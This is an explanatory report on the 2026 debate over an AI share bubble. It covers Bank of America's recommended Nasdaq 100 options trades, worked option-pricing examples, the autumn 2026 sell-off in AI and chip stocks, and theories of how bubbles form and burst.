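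AI can also replace profits a company already earns. Google Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second and below the 15% analysts expected. Chittum reported that some investors feared AI was taking business from search, and that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day despite the growth in cloud revenue. Growth in AI revenue is worth less to shareholders if some of it replaces search revenue.

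Profits are worth less to investors the later they arrive. For an investor who requires a return of 10% a year, $100 billion of profit in five years is worth about $62 billion today. If it takes ten years to arrive, it is worth about $39 billion. The extra five years remove more than a third of the value, even if every forecast about the technology is correct. Meta's Muse agent is a small example. The company said in October that Muse needed a lot of computing power, and it expected the agent to become profitable only after costs fell and its sources of revenue grew.

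### The internet companies of 2000

The internet was as useful as its supporters promised, but most people who bought internet shares at the peak lost money. Amazon's sales almost doubled between 1999 and 2001, from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion, while its shares lost more than 90% of their value. Investors who bought the shares in December 1999 and held them waited about ten years to break even.

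Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, is a closer match for Nvidia because it was already large and profitable. In March 2000 its shares cost more than 100 times its annual profits. Its sales roughly tripled over the next 25 years, yet the share price did not return to its 2000 peak until December 2025. Buyers in 2000 were right that the internet would grow, but they paid for more growth than Cisco could deliver.

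In October 2025, Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management worried about a "Cisco moment" for AI, referring to the collapse of Cisco's shares. The shares took about a year to lose 80%, though Lichtenberg described the fall as happening "almost overnight". Investors had time to sell, but many didn't because the price had recovered from earlier drops.

The most important difference between Nvidia in 2026 and Cisco was that Nvidia's shares cost far less than 100 times its profits. Nvidia's shareholders would lose as much as Cisco's did only if both its profits and the price investors pay for each dollar of profit collapsed. That could happen if customers stopped building data centres, which bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue. Cisco's sales fell by about 15% in its 2002 financial year, when telecom companies ran out of money.

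### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and he rejects the way most people use the word. By his definition, a crash shows that there was a bubble only if someone could have predicted it reliably from what investors knew at the time. A few correct guesses among many wrong ones don't count. Fama has argued that nobody can reliably identify bubbles in advance.

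Alan Greenspan's warning in December 1996 shows how hard it is to profit by selling shares that look overpriced. Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high when the S&P 500 stood at about 744. The index more than doubled by March 2000, and its lowest close after the dot-com crash, in October 2002, was still 777. An investor who sold after the speech could have bought back slightly lower during the next few months, but after that the index did not close below 744 again until early 2009.

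Fama's argument implies that anyone who called AI shares a bubble in 2026 was claiming to predict the companies' profits better than the investors who set the prices, who had read the same public evidence on capex and debt. The argument also applies to people who defended the prices, because if Nvidia's share price already reflected its growth, that growth was not a reason to expect further gains.

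The objection is weaker against claims about risk, because a forecaster can say that large losses have become more likely without saying that prices are wrong. Crashes have been more common after very steep rises, though nobody could predict when they would happen, and a company that has borrowed heavily can lose more when sales disappoint. The Bank of England's warning was a claim about risk, and so was most of what Bank of America's derivatives team told its clients.

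## How does the recommended options trade work?

A call option is the right to buy at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option is the right to sell at one. The expiry is the last day the owner can use the option. The buyer pays the seller a premium, which isn't refunded even if the option turns out to be worthless.

The press accounts of Bank of America's October note give no strikes, expiry dates or premiums for the QQQ options, so this example uses invented numbers. In it, a share of the fund costs $100 and all the options expire in three months. An options contract usually covers 100 shares, but the figures below are per share.

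### Calls and call spreads

Suppose an investor buys a call with a strike of $105 for $4. If the fund ends at $120, the investor can buy at $105 and sell at $120. That brings in $15, or $11 after the premium. If the fund ends at $100, there is no point in paying $105 for it, so the investor lets the call lapse and loses $4. The profit at expiry is:

max(S − K, 0) − premium

S is the fund's price at expiry, K is the strike, and "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. The investor breaks even at $109 and can lose at most $4.

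In a call spread, the investor also sells a call with a higher strike. Selling a $115 call for $1.50 reduces the cost of the trade from $4 to $2.50, and the profit becomes:

max(S − 105, 0) − max(S − 115, 0) − 2.50

If the fund ends at or below $105, both calls are worthless and the investor loses $2.50. Between $105 and $115, each extra dollar in the fund's price adds a dollar to the investor's result. Above $115, any further gain on the first call goes to the buyer of the second, so the profit cannot exceed $7.50, or three times the cost. The spread that the bank recommended in October 2025 could return up to seven times its price but was less likely to pay off.

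Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the strategists recommended buying calls on QQQ, but then quotes them as favouring call spreads. The spread does better than the single call unless the fund ends above $116.50. Beyond that point, only the single call keeps gaining, so an investor who buys the spread expecting a bubble to end in a final surge gives up the most profitable part of it.

### What sets the premium

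The standard formula for a call's price comes from the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who developed it in the early 1970s. For a fund that pays no dividends, it is:

C = S₀·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S₀/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S₀ is the fund's price today, r is the interest rate, T is the time to expiry in years and σ is the fund's volatility. N(x) is the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is below x. Roughly, the first term is today's value of the shares the owner may receive, and the second is today's value of the money the owner may pay for them.

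With an interest rate of 4% and volatility of 28%, the formula gives $3.93 for the $105 call and $1.43 for the $115 call, close to the prices in the example. Starting from there:

- A rise of $1 in the fund's price adds about $0.42 to the $105 call.
- Doubling the time to expiry raises its price to $6.62, since the fund has longer to climb.
- A rise of one percentage point in the interest rate adds about $0.09. The owner of a call can put off paying for the shares and earn interest in the meantime.

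Anyone can look up the fund's price, the strike, the expiry and the interest rate, but nobody knows how much the fund will move over the next three months. Traders therefore put the option's market price into the formula and solve for σ, which gives the implied volatility.

Volatility makes a call more valuable because its owner shares in large gains but not in large losses. Suppose the fund will end at either $95 or $105, with equal chances. The $105 call then pays nothing. If the prices are $80 and $120 instead, the average is still $100, but the call pays $15 half the time.

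### Why calls get expensive in a bubble

Bank of America's team associates bubbles with volatility that rises along with prices. Higher volatility makes calls more expensive just when investors who are afraid of missing out most want them, and their buying then pushes premiums up further.

Something like this happened in the spring of 2026. Goyder reported record trading in calls in April. Cboe, which runs the main US options markets, reported in *Week of 6/1/2026* (2026) that demand for options on individual shares was concentrated in calls. The ratio of put to call trading was at its lowest outside the meme-stock craze of 2021 and the late 1990s. The next week, Xu's *Week of 6/8/2026* (2026) reported a gap of 11 percentage points between the one-month implied volatilities of QQQ and the S&P 500, the widest in four years.

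The bank's June note, as quoted by Økonomisk Ugebrev, said that the premiums of ordinary calls could be "unpalatable" after the sharp rise in volatility, and gave this as a reason to prefer spreads. An investor who buys a spread pays too much for one call but also gets a high price for the other. The formula shows how far the two effects cancel out:

| Implied volatility | $105 call | $115 call | Cost of the spread |
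|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.39 | $0.49 | $1.90 |
| 28% | $3.93 | $1.43 | $2.50 |
| 36% | $5.50 | $2.64 | $2.86 |

When implied volatility rises from 20% to 36%, the price of the call more than doubles, while the price of the spread rises by only about 50%.

The table assumes that both calls have the same implied volatility. On stock indexes, implied volatility is usually lower for calls with higher strikes, and traders call this difference skew. If the implied volatility of the $115 call were 24% while that of the $105 call stayed at 28%, the investor would receive only $0.91 for the $115 call, and the spread would cost $3.02 instead of $2.50. Call spreads are therefore cheaper when the skew is flat, meaning that implied volatility differs little between strikes.

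In June 2026, the bank cited a relatively flat skew as a reason to favour QQQ spreads. When it recommended the trade the year before, the six-month skew on QQQ was close to its flattest since 2012, according to InvestmentNews, which took this as a sign that traders did not expect large moves in either direction. It is unclear whether the skew was still flat in October 2026.

### Selling before expiry

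An investor can also sell the spread early. Joe Mazzola, a strategist at the brokerage Schwab, told InvestmentNews that the 2025 trade could make money without a 10% rally, because a smaller but quick rise could let the investor sell at a profit of 30% or 40%.

The formula gives a similar figure. If the fund rises to $105 in the first month and implied volatility stays at 28%, the spread is worth about $3.45, or 38% more than it cost. But an investor who keeps the spread loses the whole $2.50 if the fund is still at $105 on the last day.

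If the fund jumps to $120 in the first month, the spread is worth about $7.70, not the full $10, because the fund could still fall before expiry. An investor who bought the spread because they feared a bubble would then have to sell for $7.70 or wait two more months for the rest and risk a crash in the meantime.

### Selling puts to pay for the spread

Selling protection against a fall in the Nasdaq 100, the strategists' suggested way to finance the trade, means selling puts. The buyer of a put has this profit at expiry:

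max(K − S, 0) − premium

The seller is on the other side, like an insurance company that collects a premium and pays out after an accident. If the investor in the example sells a $90 put for $2.50, the income covers the whole cost of the call spread. The result at expiry is then:

max(S − 105, 0) − max(S − 115, 0) − max(90 − S, 0)

The table compares this with the call spread alone and with owning one share of the fund. It leaves out dividends, interest and trading costs.

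| Fund at expiry | One share | Call spread | Call spread paid for by selling a put |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | +$20 | +$7.50 | +$10 |
| $108 | +$8 | +$0.50 | +$3 |
| $100 | $0 | −$2.50 | $0 |
| $88 | −$12 | −$2.50 | −$2 |
| $70 | −$30 | −$2.50 | −$20 |

No trade in the table combines low cost, limited risk and all of the market's gains, although the news reports could suggest that the bank had found one. The call spread limits the loss to $2.50, but it also caps the gain, and it loses money if the fund's price doesn't change. The share does better than the spread whenever the fund ends above $97.50, so the spread is worth buying only for someone who takes the possibility of a larger fall seriously.

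Selling the put removes the initial cost and leaves the investor $2.50 better off than with the call spread alone, as long as the fund stays at or above $90. Below $87.50, the investor does worse than with the spread alone and loses another dollar for every dollar the fund falls. If the fund went to zero, the investor would lose $90. The strategists' phrase about limited risk refers to call spreads in the reports that quote it, and is no longer true once the client sells a put to pay for one.

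Al Bayan mistakenly describes the financed version as a partial hedge, perhaps because it loses less than a share does. At a price of $70, the financed spread loses $20 and the share loses $30. But a reader who already owned a share of the fund and added the spread as a hedge would lose $50 at that price instead of $30.

That reader would need to buy a put instead. With a $90 put that cost $2.50, the owner of one share would lose $12.50 if the price fell to $70. Dong Jing (董静) reported in *“个股 vs 指数”波动率分化！美股热门交易* (2026) that Alon Rosin of the investment bank Oppenheimer recommended a similar approach in late September, which was to own a few carefully chosen shares and buy puts on QQQ or an S&P 500 fund. A put with a fixed strike of $90 gives little protection once the fund has climbed to $120. To address this, Bank of America's June note included put spreads whose strikes move up with the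 market.

Clients who sell the $90 put can limit their potential loss by also buying an $80 put for perhaps $1. The whole trade then costs $1 and can lose at most $11. It is unclear from the accounts whether the strategists had this in mind or meant selling puts outright.

How much the seller gets for the puts also matters. In June the team thought that QQQ puts were good value for buyers compared with S&P 500 puts. It attributed this partly to the growth of autocallables, investments that pay a high income as long as an index stays above a set level. Dealers hedge these products with options, and the team believed that this hedging held down the implied volatility of long-dated Nasdaq puts when the market fell. On June 5, for example, the Nasdaq 100 fell by about 5% and long-dated implied volatility also fell, although it normally rises when the index drops.

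If that was still true in October, clients who sold long-dated puts on the index were selling options the bank had recently considered cheap. But the relationship may have changed over the summer, and shorter-dated puts are less affected.

### How many spreads to buy

"Limited risk" means that the loss on each spread is limited, but an investor who buys many spreads can still lose much of their savings. Someone who would otherwise buy one share for $100 can buy one spread for $2.50 and keep $97.50 in cash. At 4% interest, the cash earns about $1 in three months, so the most they can lose is about $1.50.

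The same investor could put the whole $100 into 40 spreads. If the fund ended at $120, the spreads would make a $300 profit, but if it ended at or below $105, the investor would lose everything, whether the market had crashed or stayed flat. The strategists' comparison with owning shares makes sense only if the investor keeps most of the money out of the trade.

A put that costs nothing at the start also ties up money. Brokers require put sellers to deposit collateral and ask for more when the fund's price falls. An investor who cannot provide it may have to close the position at a bad moment, even if the fund would have recovered before expiry.

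### Options that also depend on interest rates

The note suggested hybrids for professionals. These contracts pay only if the Nasdaq 100 and interest rates both rise. Suppose the $105 call from the example pays out only if a particular interest rate is higher at expiry than it was at the start. If the fund ends at $120, the owner receives $15 if the rate has risen, but nothing if it has fallen by even a hundredth of a percentage point.

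The second condition lowers the price more when the two conditions are less likely to be met together. In an example with 100 equally likely outcomes, the fund ends above $105 in 40 and the interest rate rises in 50. If shares and rates move independently, both happen in about 20. The hybrid should then cost about half as much as the plain call, assuming the average payout is the same whether or not rates rise.

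But higher rates usually hurt technology shares. A dealer who expects that pattern to continue might count only 12 outcomes in which both rise and sell the hybrid for about 30% of the plain call's price. If the dealer is wrong, the buyer gets a bargain. The strategists had a recent example of both rising, since yields and the Nasdaq 100 had been going up before the October note.

The only public figure for the discount is the bank's estimate in its June note that these hybrids were about 60% cheaper than ordinary calls. Bao gives the same number. A 60% discount would reduce the price of the $105 call from $4 to $1.60. In the imagined outcomes, it means the fund and the interest rate rise together 16 times out of 100. The same estimate covered a version that pays if the Nasdaq 100 rises while the euro falls against the dollar.

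The most a hybrid's buyer can lose is the premium, but they will lose all of it in some markets where the ordinary call would have paid well. For instance, the hybrid would probably be worthless if AI shares rallied because investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates. Hybrids also don't trade on an exchange where clients could check the price or sell to someone else, and clients depend on the dealer to pay. These are good reasons to leave hybrids to professionals.

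### Volatile shares in a calmer fund

Options on QQQ can be fairly cheap even when many of its shares are very volatile, because low correlation between shares holds down the volatility of the index. In an index of 100 equally weighted shares, each with a volatility of 47%, a drop in the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.17 lowers index volatility from about 28% to about 20%. In the earlier table, that drop in volatility cuts the price of the $105 call from $3.93 to $2.39 and the cost of the spread from $2.50 to $1.90.

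The effect was very large in 2026, at least in the S&P 500. In early June the implied volatility of individual shares was a record 29 percentage points above that of the index, which Cboe attributed to historically low correlation. The gap reached 31 points a month later, according to Cboe's *Week of 7/6/2026* (2026). On July 23, Saxo (2026), a Danish bank and broker, listed an implied correlation of 7.54 for the next three months, on a scale that runs up to 100. Option prices therefore allowed for almost no common movement among the index's largest companies.

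By late September the implied volatility of individual technology shares had been falling for about two months, but Dong Jing reported that the gap between single-share and index volatility was widening again. Many hedge funds were trading on this gap by buying options on individual companies and selling options on the index. Their selling tends to make index options cheaper, which helps anyone who wants to buy calls. Kris Sidial of the investment firm Ambrus Group thought too many funds held the same position. If they all had to close it at once, they would be buying back index options together, which could push prices back up.

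QQQ benefited less than the S&P 500 did. The main measure of the Nasdaq 100's implied volatility was 26.74 on July 23, 61% higher than the VIX, the equivalent for the S&P 500. A few weeks earlier, Cboe's *Week of 6/29/2026* (2026) had placed the Nasdaq 100's implied volatility in the top 2% of its past readings. QQQ options were therefore cheap only compared with options on the companies in the fund.

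Analysts disagreed about what caused the difference in volatility between the Nasdaq 100 and the S&P 500. Bank of America wrote in June that correlation was historically low in the Nasdaq 100 as well, and that the index was more volatile mainly because its individual shares were. In July SpotGamma, a company that sells options data, argued that most of the difference came from correlation, which was well above the S&P 500's because a few similar companies dominate the Nasdaq 100. Both claims about correlation can be true, since it may be low by the Nasdaq 100's own standards and still higher than in the S&P 500. Their explanations of the main cause conflict, although the bank was discussing actual price moves and SpotGamma was discussing option prices.

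Low correlation is risky for people who sell puts, because shares that move independently in a calm market tend to fall together in a panic. If the correlation in the 100-share index jumped to 0.7, index volatility would rise to about 39% even if each share's volatility stayed the same. If this happened after one month, and the fund in the main example dropped to $90, buying back the $90 put would cost around $5.50, more than twice what the investor had received for it. Yet the put would pay nothing if the fund stayed at $90 until expiry.

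## What happened after the warning?

The note went out on the day the market peaked. On October 6 the Nasdaq 100 closed at a record 31,224.47, according to dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), and the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599.79. The S&P 500 closed at a record too, 7,818.95. (The 7,843 points in that day's headlines was its high during trading.)

Reuters called the rally broad, which was true on the New York Stock Exchange, where almost twice as many shares rose as fell. Ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors also gained. But on the Nasdaq exchange 2,394 shares rose and 2,378 fell, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite reached a record even though 182 of its companies hit new lows for the year and only 61 hit new highs. This is a very clear case of poor breadth, although many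 of those companies are too small to be in the Nasdaq 100.

News agencies mostly follow the Composite, so the record of the sell-off is fuller for that index:

| Date | Nasdaq Composite close | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 27,599.79 | – |
| October 20 | 26,424.82 | 4.3% |
| November 5 | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | 12.4% |

### OpenAI's revenue and the October sell-off

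On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Two months earlier the press had widely reported $68 billion. Shares had opened lower that morning, and they fell faster after the report. The Composite lost 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle 5.5%, Intel 5.3% and Nvidia 2.9%.

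Much of the gap between the two revenue figures seems to have come from accounting. An anonymous source said the $68 billion included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, which made it easier to compare with Anthropic's figures, while the $50 billion was net. If a partner sells $10 of access to an OpenAI model and passes $2 on to OpenAI, the gross figure includes $10 and the net figure includes $2. So the report didn't show that customers had left, and OpenAI told the same investors that its revenue was still growing fast. But OpenAI has to pay for its computing power out of net revenue, and Oracle and CoreWeave depend on such payments.

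The day's losses also show why a narrow rally can be fragile. A single report about an unlisted company pulled down the shares of cloud providers, chipmakers and a server maker, because they all relied on the same spending.

The following week was worse. The Composite fell 4.5%, its worst week since June. A fund of semiconductor shares lost 10.5% and a fund of memory-chip makers lost 18.8%, as Duru (2026), in *Damage from the AI Trade Weighs on Market Breadth*, reported. There were several plausible causes, and they arrived almost together:

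- Anthropic's revenue growth slowed, though the company reported positive cash flow.
- The research company Gartner warned on October 14 that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030.
- The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya drew attention to the worsening terms on CoreWeave's debt, which stood at $35.6 billion at the end of June.
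- Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, rose to 2.6% in September from 2.4% in August. Producers' prices for finished goods rose 2.6% in a single month, mostly because of energy.

The inflation figures made further interest rate rises more likely, and higher rates hurt companies that borrow heavily. On October 14, the day of the first inflation report, the Composite fell 1.9% and the S&P 500 had its worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). Nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the week's fall. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Ends Almost Unchanged After a Volatile Session for AI Stocks* (2026) emphasized doubts about whether AI companies could keep borrowing as bond yields rose, an explanation that includes both the company news and the inflation news.

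Chip shares recovered some ground on October 19, when the Composite gained 1.1%. Three days later the Composite fell 2.6%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). AI shares dragged down markets around the world that day.

### November 5 and after

The largest fall came two days after the midterm elections. On November 5 the Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The index must have closed near 25,730 the day before, about 7% below its record, so this session accounted for more than two-fifths of the decline up to that point.

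Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed three worries: how companies would finance AI, what they would earn from it, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. Investors had been worrying about the first two for weeks, but the third was new. It had little to do with whether AI shares had been overpriced in October, since a stricter Congress would lower the industry's expected profits regardless of what investors had paid.

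Buyers came back quickly. The S&P 500 rose 2.35% on November 9, its biggest one-day gain since April, and technology shares rose 3.73%. The recovery didn't last for chipmakers. The PHLX semiconductor index fell more than 10% in both October and November and lost a quarter of its value over the two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

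The Guardian reported on December 4 that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets and had struggled to increase its sales since September, and technology shares fell, according to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). This was worse news than the October report because it concerned a shortfall in sales, while the October report concerned a different way of counting them. The Composite fell to 24,187 that day, according to Xinhua, slightly below its close on November 5.

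### More shares rose as the leaders fell

Breadth improved during the sell-off. The share of US stocks above their 50-day averages rose from 28.3% on October 16 to 38.2% a week later, even though the Composite had another bad week (Duru, 2026, *Market Breadth Leaves A Topping AI Trade Behind*). Investors bought shares in financial, health care and software companies, and in some consumer companies.

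An index can fall while its breadth improves. In the earlier example of ten companies, two of which make up half the index, the index would fall 4% if those two fell 10% and the other eight each rose 2%.

Shares that investors usually buy for safety gained the most. Consumer staples companies around the world rose 10.6% in October, their best month since 1998, and health care companies rose 9.8%. These figures come from *Defensive stampede risks turning 'safe' stocks into the next bubble* (Gibson, 2026), which relied on Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory company deVere. Green argued that investors had crowded into a small group of supposedly safe shares and made them expensive. DeVere sells advice on spreading investments, so his warning suits its business, but by October 23 health care also had the highest score of any asset on Bank of America's own bubble indicator.

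The October note's claim that low breadth typically lasts until a bubble bursts fits these events well if the bubble burst on or soon after October 6. Breadth was poor up to the last record and for more than a week afterwards, and the share of stocks above their 200-day averages hit a new low for the year in the week to October 16. Breadth then recovered as the leading stocks fell, much as utility shares rose in 2000 while the Nasdaq collapsed.

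However, an ordinary shift between sectors would look the same at this stage. Investors who decide that chipmakers have risen enough and that drug companies have been left behind will also push the leaders' shares down and other companies' shares up. Duru saw the October moves this way and pointed out that a trade can end without a bubble bursting.

The size of the fall in the whole market helps a little in telling the two apart. If investors only move money from one sector to another, the market should roughly hold its level, as it did at first. On October 20 the S&P 500 was 1.4% below its record, while the Composite was 4.3% below its own. By November 24, however, the S&P 500 was down 7.9%. Gains in safe shares were no longer making up for losses elsewhere, so a simple rotation describes October better than November.

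The improvement in breadth was also fairly small. More than 60% of stocks were still below their 50-day averages. The share of stocks above their 200-day averages was 43.9% on October 23, barely up from 43.2% on October 2, and small-company stocks had stalled. A ten-point jump in the 50-day measure within a week is encouraging, but that measure moves quickly in both directions.

The claim that breadth stays low until the bubble bursts is also circular if an analyst treats a recovery in breadth as the sign of the burst, because no outcome could then disprove it. Testing the claim requires a separate definition of the burst, such as a fall of a certain size. By early December, the market had not yet fallen far enough to meet most such definitions.

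### What the fall did to the three positions

Nobody outside the bank's client list can work out what the October trade made or lost without knowing its strikes, expiry dates and premiums. The invented example from the discussion of options can still show roughly how the alternatives compare. In that example, the fund costs $100 on October 6. The investor can buy one share, buy a call spread with strikes of $105 and $115 for $2.50, or buy the same spread and pay for it by selling a $90 put. All the options last three months.

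The Nasdaq 100 probably fell by about as much as the Composite, since the same giant companies dominate both, but its loss could have been a few points larger or smaller. The table therefore gives a range, with the Composite's 12.4% in the middle:

| Fund's fall by expiry | One share | Call spread | Call spread paid for by selling a put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$10 | −$2.50 | $0 |
| 12.4% | −$12.40 | −$2.50 | −$2.40 |
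| 15% | −$15 | −$2.50 | −$5 |
| 20% | −$20 | −$2.50 | −$10 |

After a 12.4% fall, the two options positions lose almost the same amount, and both lose far less than the share. Their losses are close only because of the numbers chosen. A client who had sold a $95 put instead would owe $7.40 at expiry but would have received a somewhat higher premium, while the seller of an $80 put would owe nothing.

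The expiry date matters just as much. Three-month options bought on October 6 would still have had about a month to run on December 4. A client closing the financed position that day would have had to buy back the put, worth about $4.00 to $4.70 under the standard formula with implied volatility between 28% and 35%. The call spread would have been worth a few cents, so closing the position would have cost more than $4, compared with $2.40 if the client waited until expiry and the fund stayed where it was.

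If the options had expired on November 4, the put would have cost its seller nothing, because the index was then only about 7% below its peak. A day later it was down almost 12%. A six-month spread, like the one the bank recommended in October 2025, would have had until the spring to recover, but the fund would need to climb about 20% from its December level just to reach the lower strike of $105.

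The hybrid contracts that paid only if both the Nasdaq 100 and interest rates rose would have paid nothing at any of these prices, even if rates rose.

### What the bank said next

In late October, the bank's analysts drew another comparison with the dot-com bubble. Health care, materials and consumer staples shares had gained between 12% and 15% since the start of the year as investors reduced their exposure to AI, Al Bayan reported on October 30. The analysts wrote that health care and materials had briefly beaten the S&P 500 in January 2000, before risky assets began their long fall.

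The timing of this parallel doesn't match well. In 2000 the defensive shares had their good month about two months before the Nasdaq peaked, while in 2026 their exceptional month began around the peak and fell mostly after it. Different sectors also beat the index briefly in most years, so a single January is weak evidence.

In remarks about 2027 that Zhitong reported in Chinese on November 11, Savita Subramanian said of the S&P 500, "We are not particularly bullish on this index". She called it the most crowded ticker in the world and worried that investors have never seen what happens when money flows out of S&P 500 funds, because it has flowed in every year for three or four decades.

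Her June forecast was looking more accurate by November 24, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,201, only 1.4% above her year-end target of 7,100.

The bank's fullest outlook came from Hartnett in late November. 吳 (2026), in *美國銀行示警2027硬著陸風險 標普500恐下探6666點*, set out three scenarios for the S&P 500 in 2027:

| Scenario | S&P 500 | Change from November 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard landing, with a painful economic slowdown | 6,666 | −7% |
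| Soft landing, the bank's main forecast | 7,777 | +8% |
| An extreme AI boom | 8,888 | +23% |

The repeated digits suggest that Hartnett did not mean these figures as precise calculations. Still, the middle figure is slightly below the October 6 record, even though it assumes world growth of more than 3% and a long series of interest rate cuts in the second half of 2027.

Hartnett thought investors were underrating the risk of a hard landing more than any other. Only 3% of the fund managers in the bank's November survey expected one within 12 months. The managers surveyed had cut their cash holdings from 3.9% to 3.6% since October, and investors had put $310 billion into share funds worldwide in four weeks. Hartnett also thought the common forecast of 15–20% profit growth was too high, partly because spending on AI might slow.

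The survey suggests that fund managers were more confident than the market reports implied. They were running down their cash, which they would be unlikely to do if they believed a bubble had just burst. But their confidence doesn't show that they were right, since American savers also kept putting money into share funds in 2000 after the Nasdaq had started to fall.

Hartnett repeated in early December that share prices did not fully reflect the risks to the economy, according to *BofA-Hartnett* (2026). Earlier the same week, Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley had told investors to buy, saying that the next phase of the bull market was beginning.

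Most of these later statements came from colleagues of the derivatives team, which had written the October note on the Nasdaq 100. Hartnett and Subramanian based their forecasts for a broader index on profits, growth and fund flows. A fall in 2027 would support their outlook, but it would not show that the derivatives team's argument about the narrow rally was right.

### Why a fall of 12% settles little

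Investors commonly call a fall of 10% or more a correction and a fall of 20% or more a bear market. By early December the Composite had entered a correction, and the chip index was well into a bear market.

A 12% fall can happen without any bubble. In the simplest model of a share's value, the price equals next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which the payout grows:

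price = payout / (required return − growth)

With a payout of $3, a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the share is worth $100. If the required return rises to 8.4%, it is worth about $88. An increase of less than half a percentage point therefore cuts the price by 12%, even if every investor was sensible before and after. Higher interest rates and more expensive credit for AI companies could easily have caused a fall of that size in the autumn of 2026, as could slightly lower expectations of growth after the news about OpenAI.

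The fall doesn't show that shares were fairly priced either. If prices had risen far beyond what profits could justify, most of the excess remained in December. US technology shares were up about 32% for the year at the end of October, according to Al Bayan, so even a heavy loss in November would have left many owners with a gain.

History gives examples of both endings. These are well-known falls in the Nasdaq Composite, measured from one closing record to the lowest close before the next:

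| Record | Largest fall | Next record |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | about 30% | late 1998 |
| March 2000 | 78% | April 2015 |
| August 2018 | about 24% | April 2019 |
| February 2020 | 30% | June 2020 |
| November 2021 | 36% | February 2024 |
| July 2024 | 13% | October 2024 |
| December 2024 | 24% | June 2025 |

The list is a selection, so it shows how much the outcomes vary but not how likely each one is. In every case the index was at some point down 12%, and an investor on that day could not have known which outcome would follow. The 1998 fall is the most instructive because it happened in the middle of what nearly everyone now calls a bubble. The index lost almost a third of its value, recovered within months, and then more than doubled before the bubble burst.

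The collapse of 2000 began much faster than the fall of 2026. The Composite was down about 12% within three weeks of its March 2000 peak and about a third after five weeks. In 2026 it took a month to lose 12%, then changed little over the next month. A slower start does not reliably mean a smaller decline. The Composite was down about 10% two months after both its November 2021 and July 2024 records. It went on to lose more than a third in the first case, but set a new record in less than two more months in the second.

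Chipmakers' shares may be the first to show whether the warning was right. Greenwood and colleagues, whose study of industries that had doubled in price gives the best available estimate of the odds of a crash, defined a crash as a fall of 40% within two years. To meet that definition, the PHLX index would have to fall another 20% from its end-of-November level by the autumn of 2028, which would put it 40% below where it started October.

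## Was it good advice?

Selling early and staying out because of a suspected bubble can be very expensive. QQQ's price rose about 548% in the ten years to May 2026, according to Barchart (2026). Investors who left technology shares near the start of that period because they thought them overpriced missed most of the gains.

### Why stay in a suspected bubble?

Many economists used to assume that well-informed investors would end a bubble by selling overpriced shares. This "has been the main argument for why bubbles could not happen", the economist Stefan Nagel said in Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks*.

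Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, built a model in which informed investors stay in instead. The share price grows at a rate *g*, which is higher than the interest rate *r*. Until some date t₀, real improvements in the business justify this growth. After that, fair value grows only at *r*, but over-optimistic investors keep the price growing at *g*. In the simplest version, the excess makes up this fraction of the price:

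β = 1 − e^(−(g − r)(t − t₀))

If the price grows 20% a year and the interest rate is 4%, the excess is about 15% of the price after one year and 27% after two.

Informed investors notice the problem one after another, and none of them knows how many noticed earlier. The bubble bursts once a certain fraction of them have sold. No investor can burst it alone, so each has to guess how long the others will wait.

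An investor in this position should stay in as long as

h < (g − r) / β

where *h* is the investor's own estimate of the crash rate. For the two-year-old bubble in the example, the limit is 0.16 / 0.27, or about 0.58 a year, which is slightly under 5% a month. An investor who puts the risk of a crash in the next month at 3% should therefore stay, even if a crash is certain to come eventually.

If informed investors notice a bubble at very different times, their selling never reaches the critical level, and the bubble grows until something else ends it. If they notice it at closer to the same time, they burst it sooner, though still after a substantial rise. News can have an outsized effect in this model because everyone sees it at once and can sell together. The October 8, 2026 report on OpenAI's revenue may be an example, because AI shares fell sharply even though much of the surprise came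 from accounting. But investors may just have lowered their profit forecasts.

The model assumes that a bubble exists and that informed investors recognise it, which is what people disputed about AI shares in 2026. It also implies that only some informed investors can get out before the crash, so a plan to leave just in time cannot work for everyone who follows it. The owner of a call spread doesn't need to get out in time, because they can lose no more than they paid for it. This is probably the best theoretical argument for Bank of America's advice.

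### What hedge funds did before March 2000

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) studied the holdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the US regulator between 1998 and 2000. It focused on the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these companies made up 31% of the managers' share portfolios, compared with 21% of the whole market.

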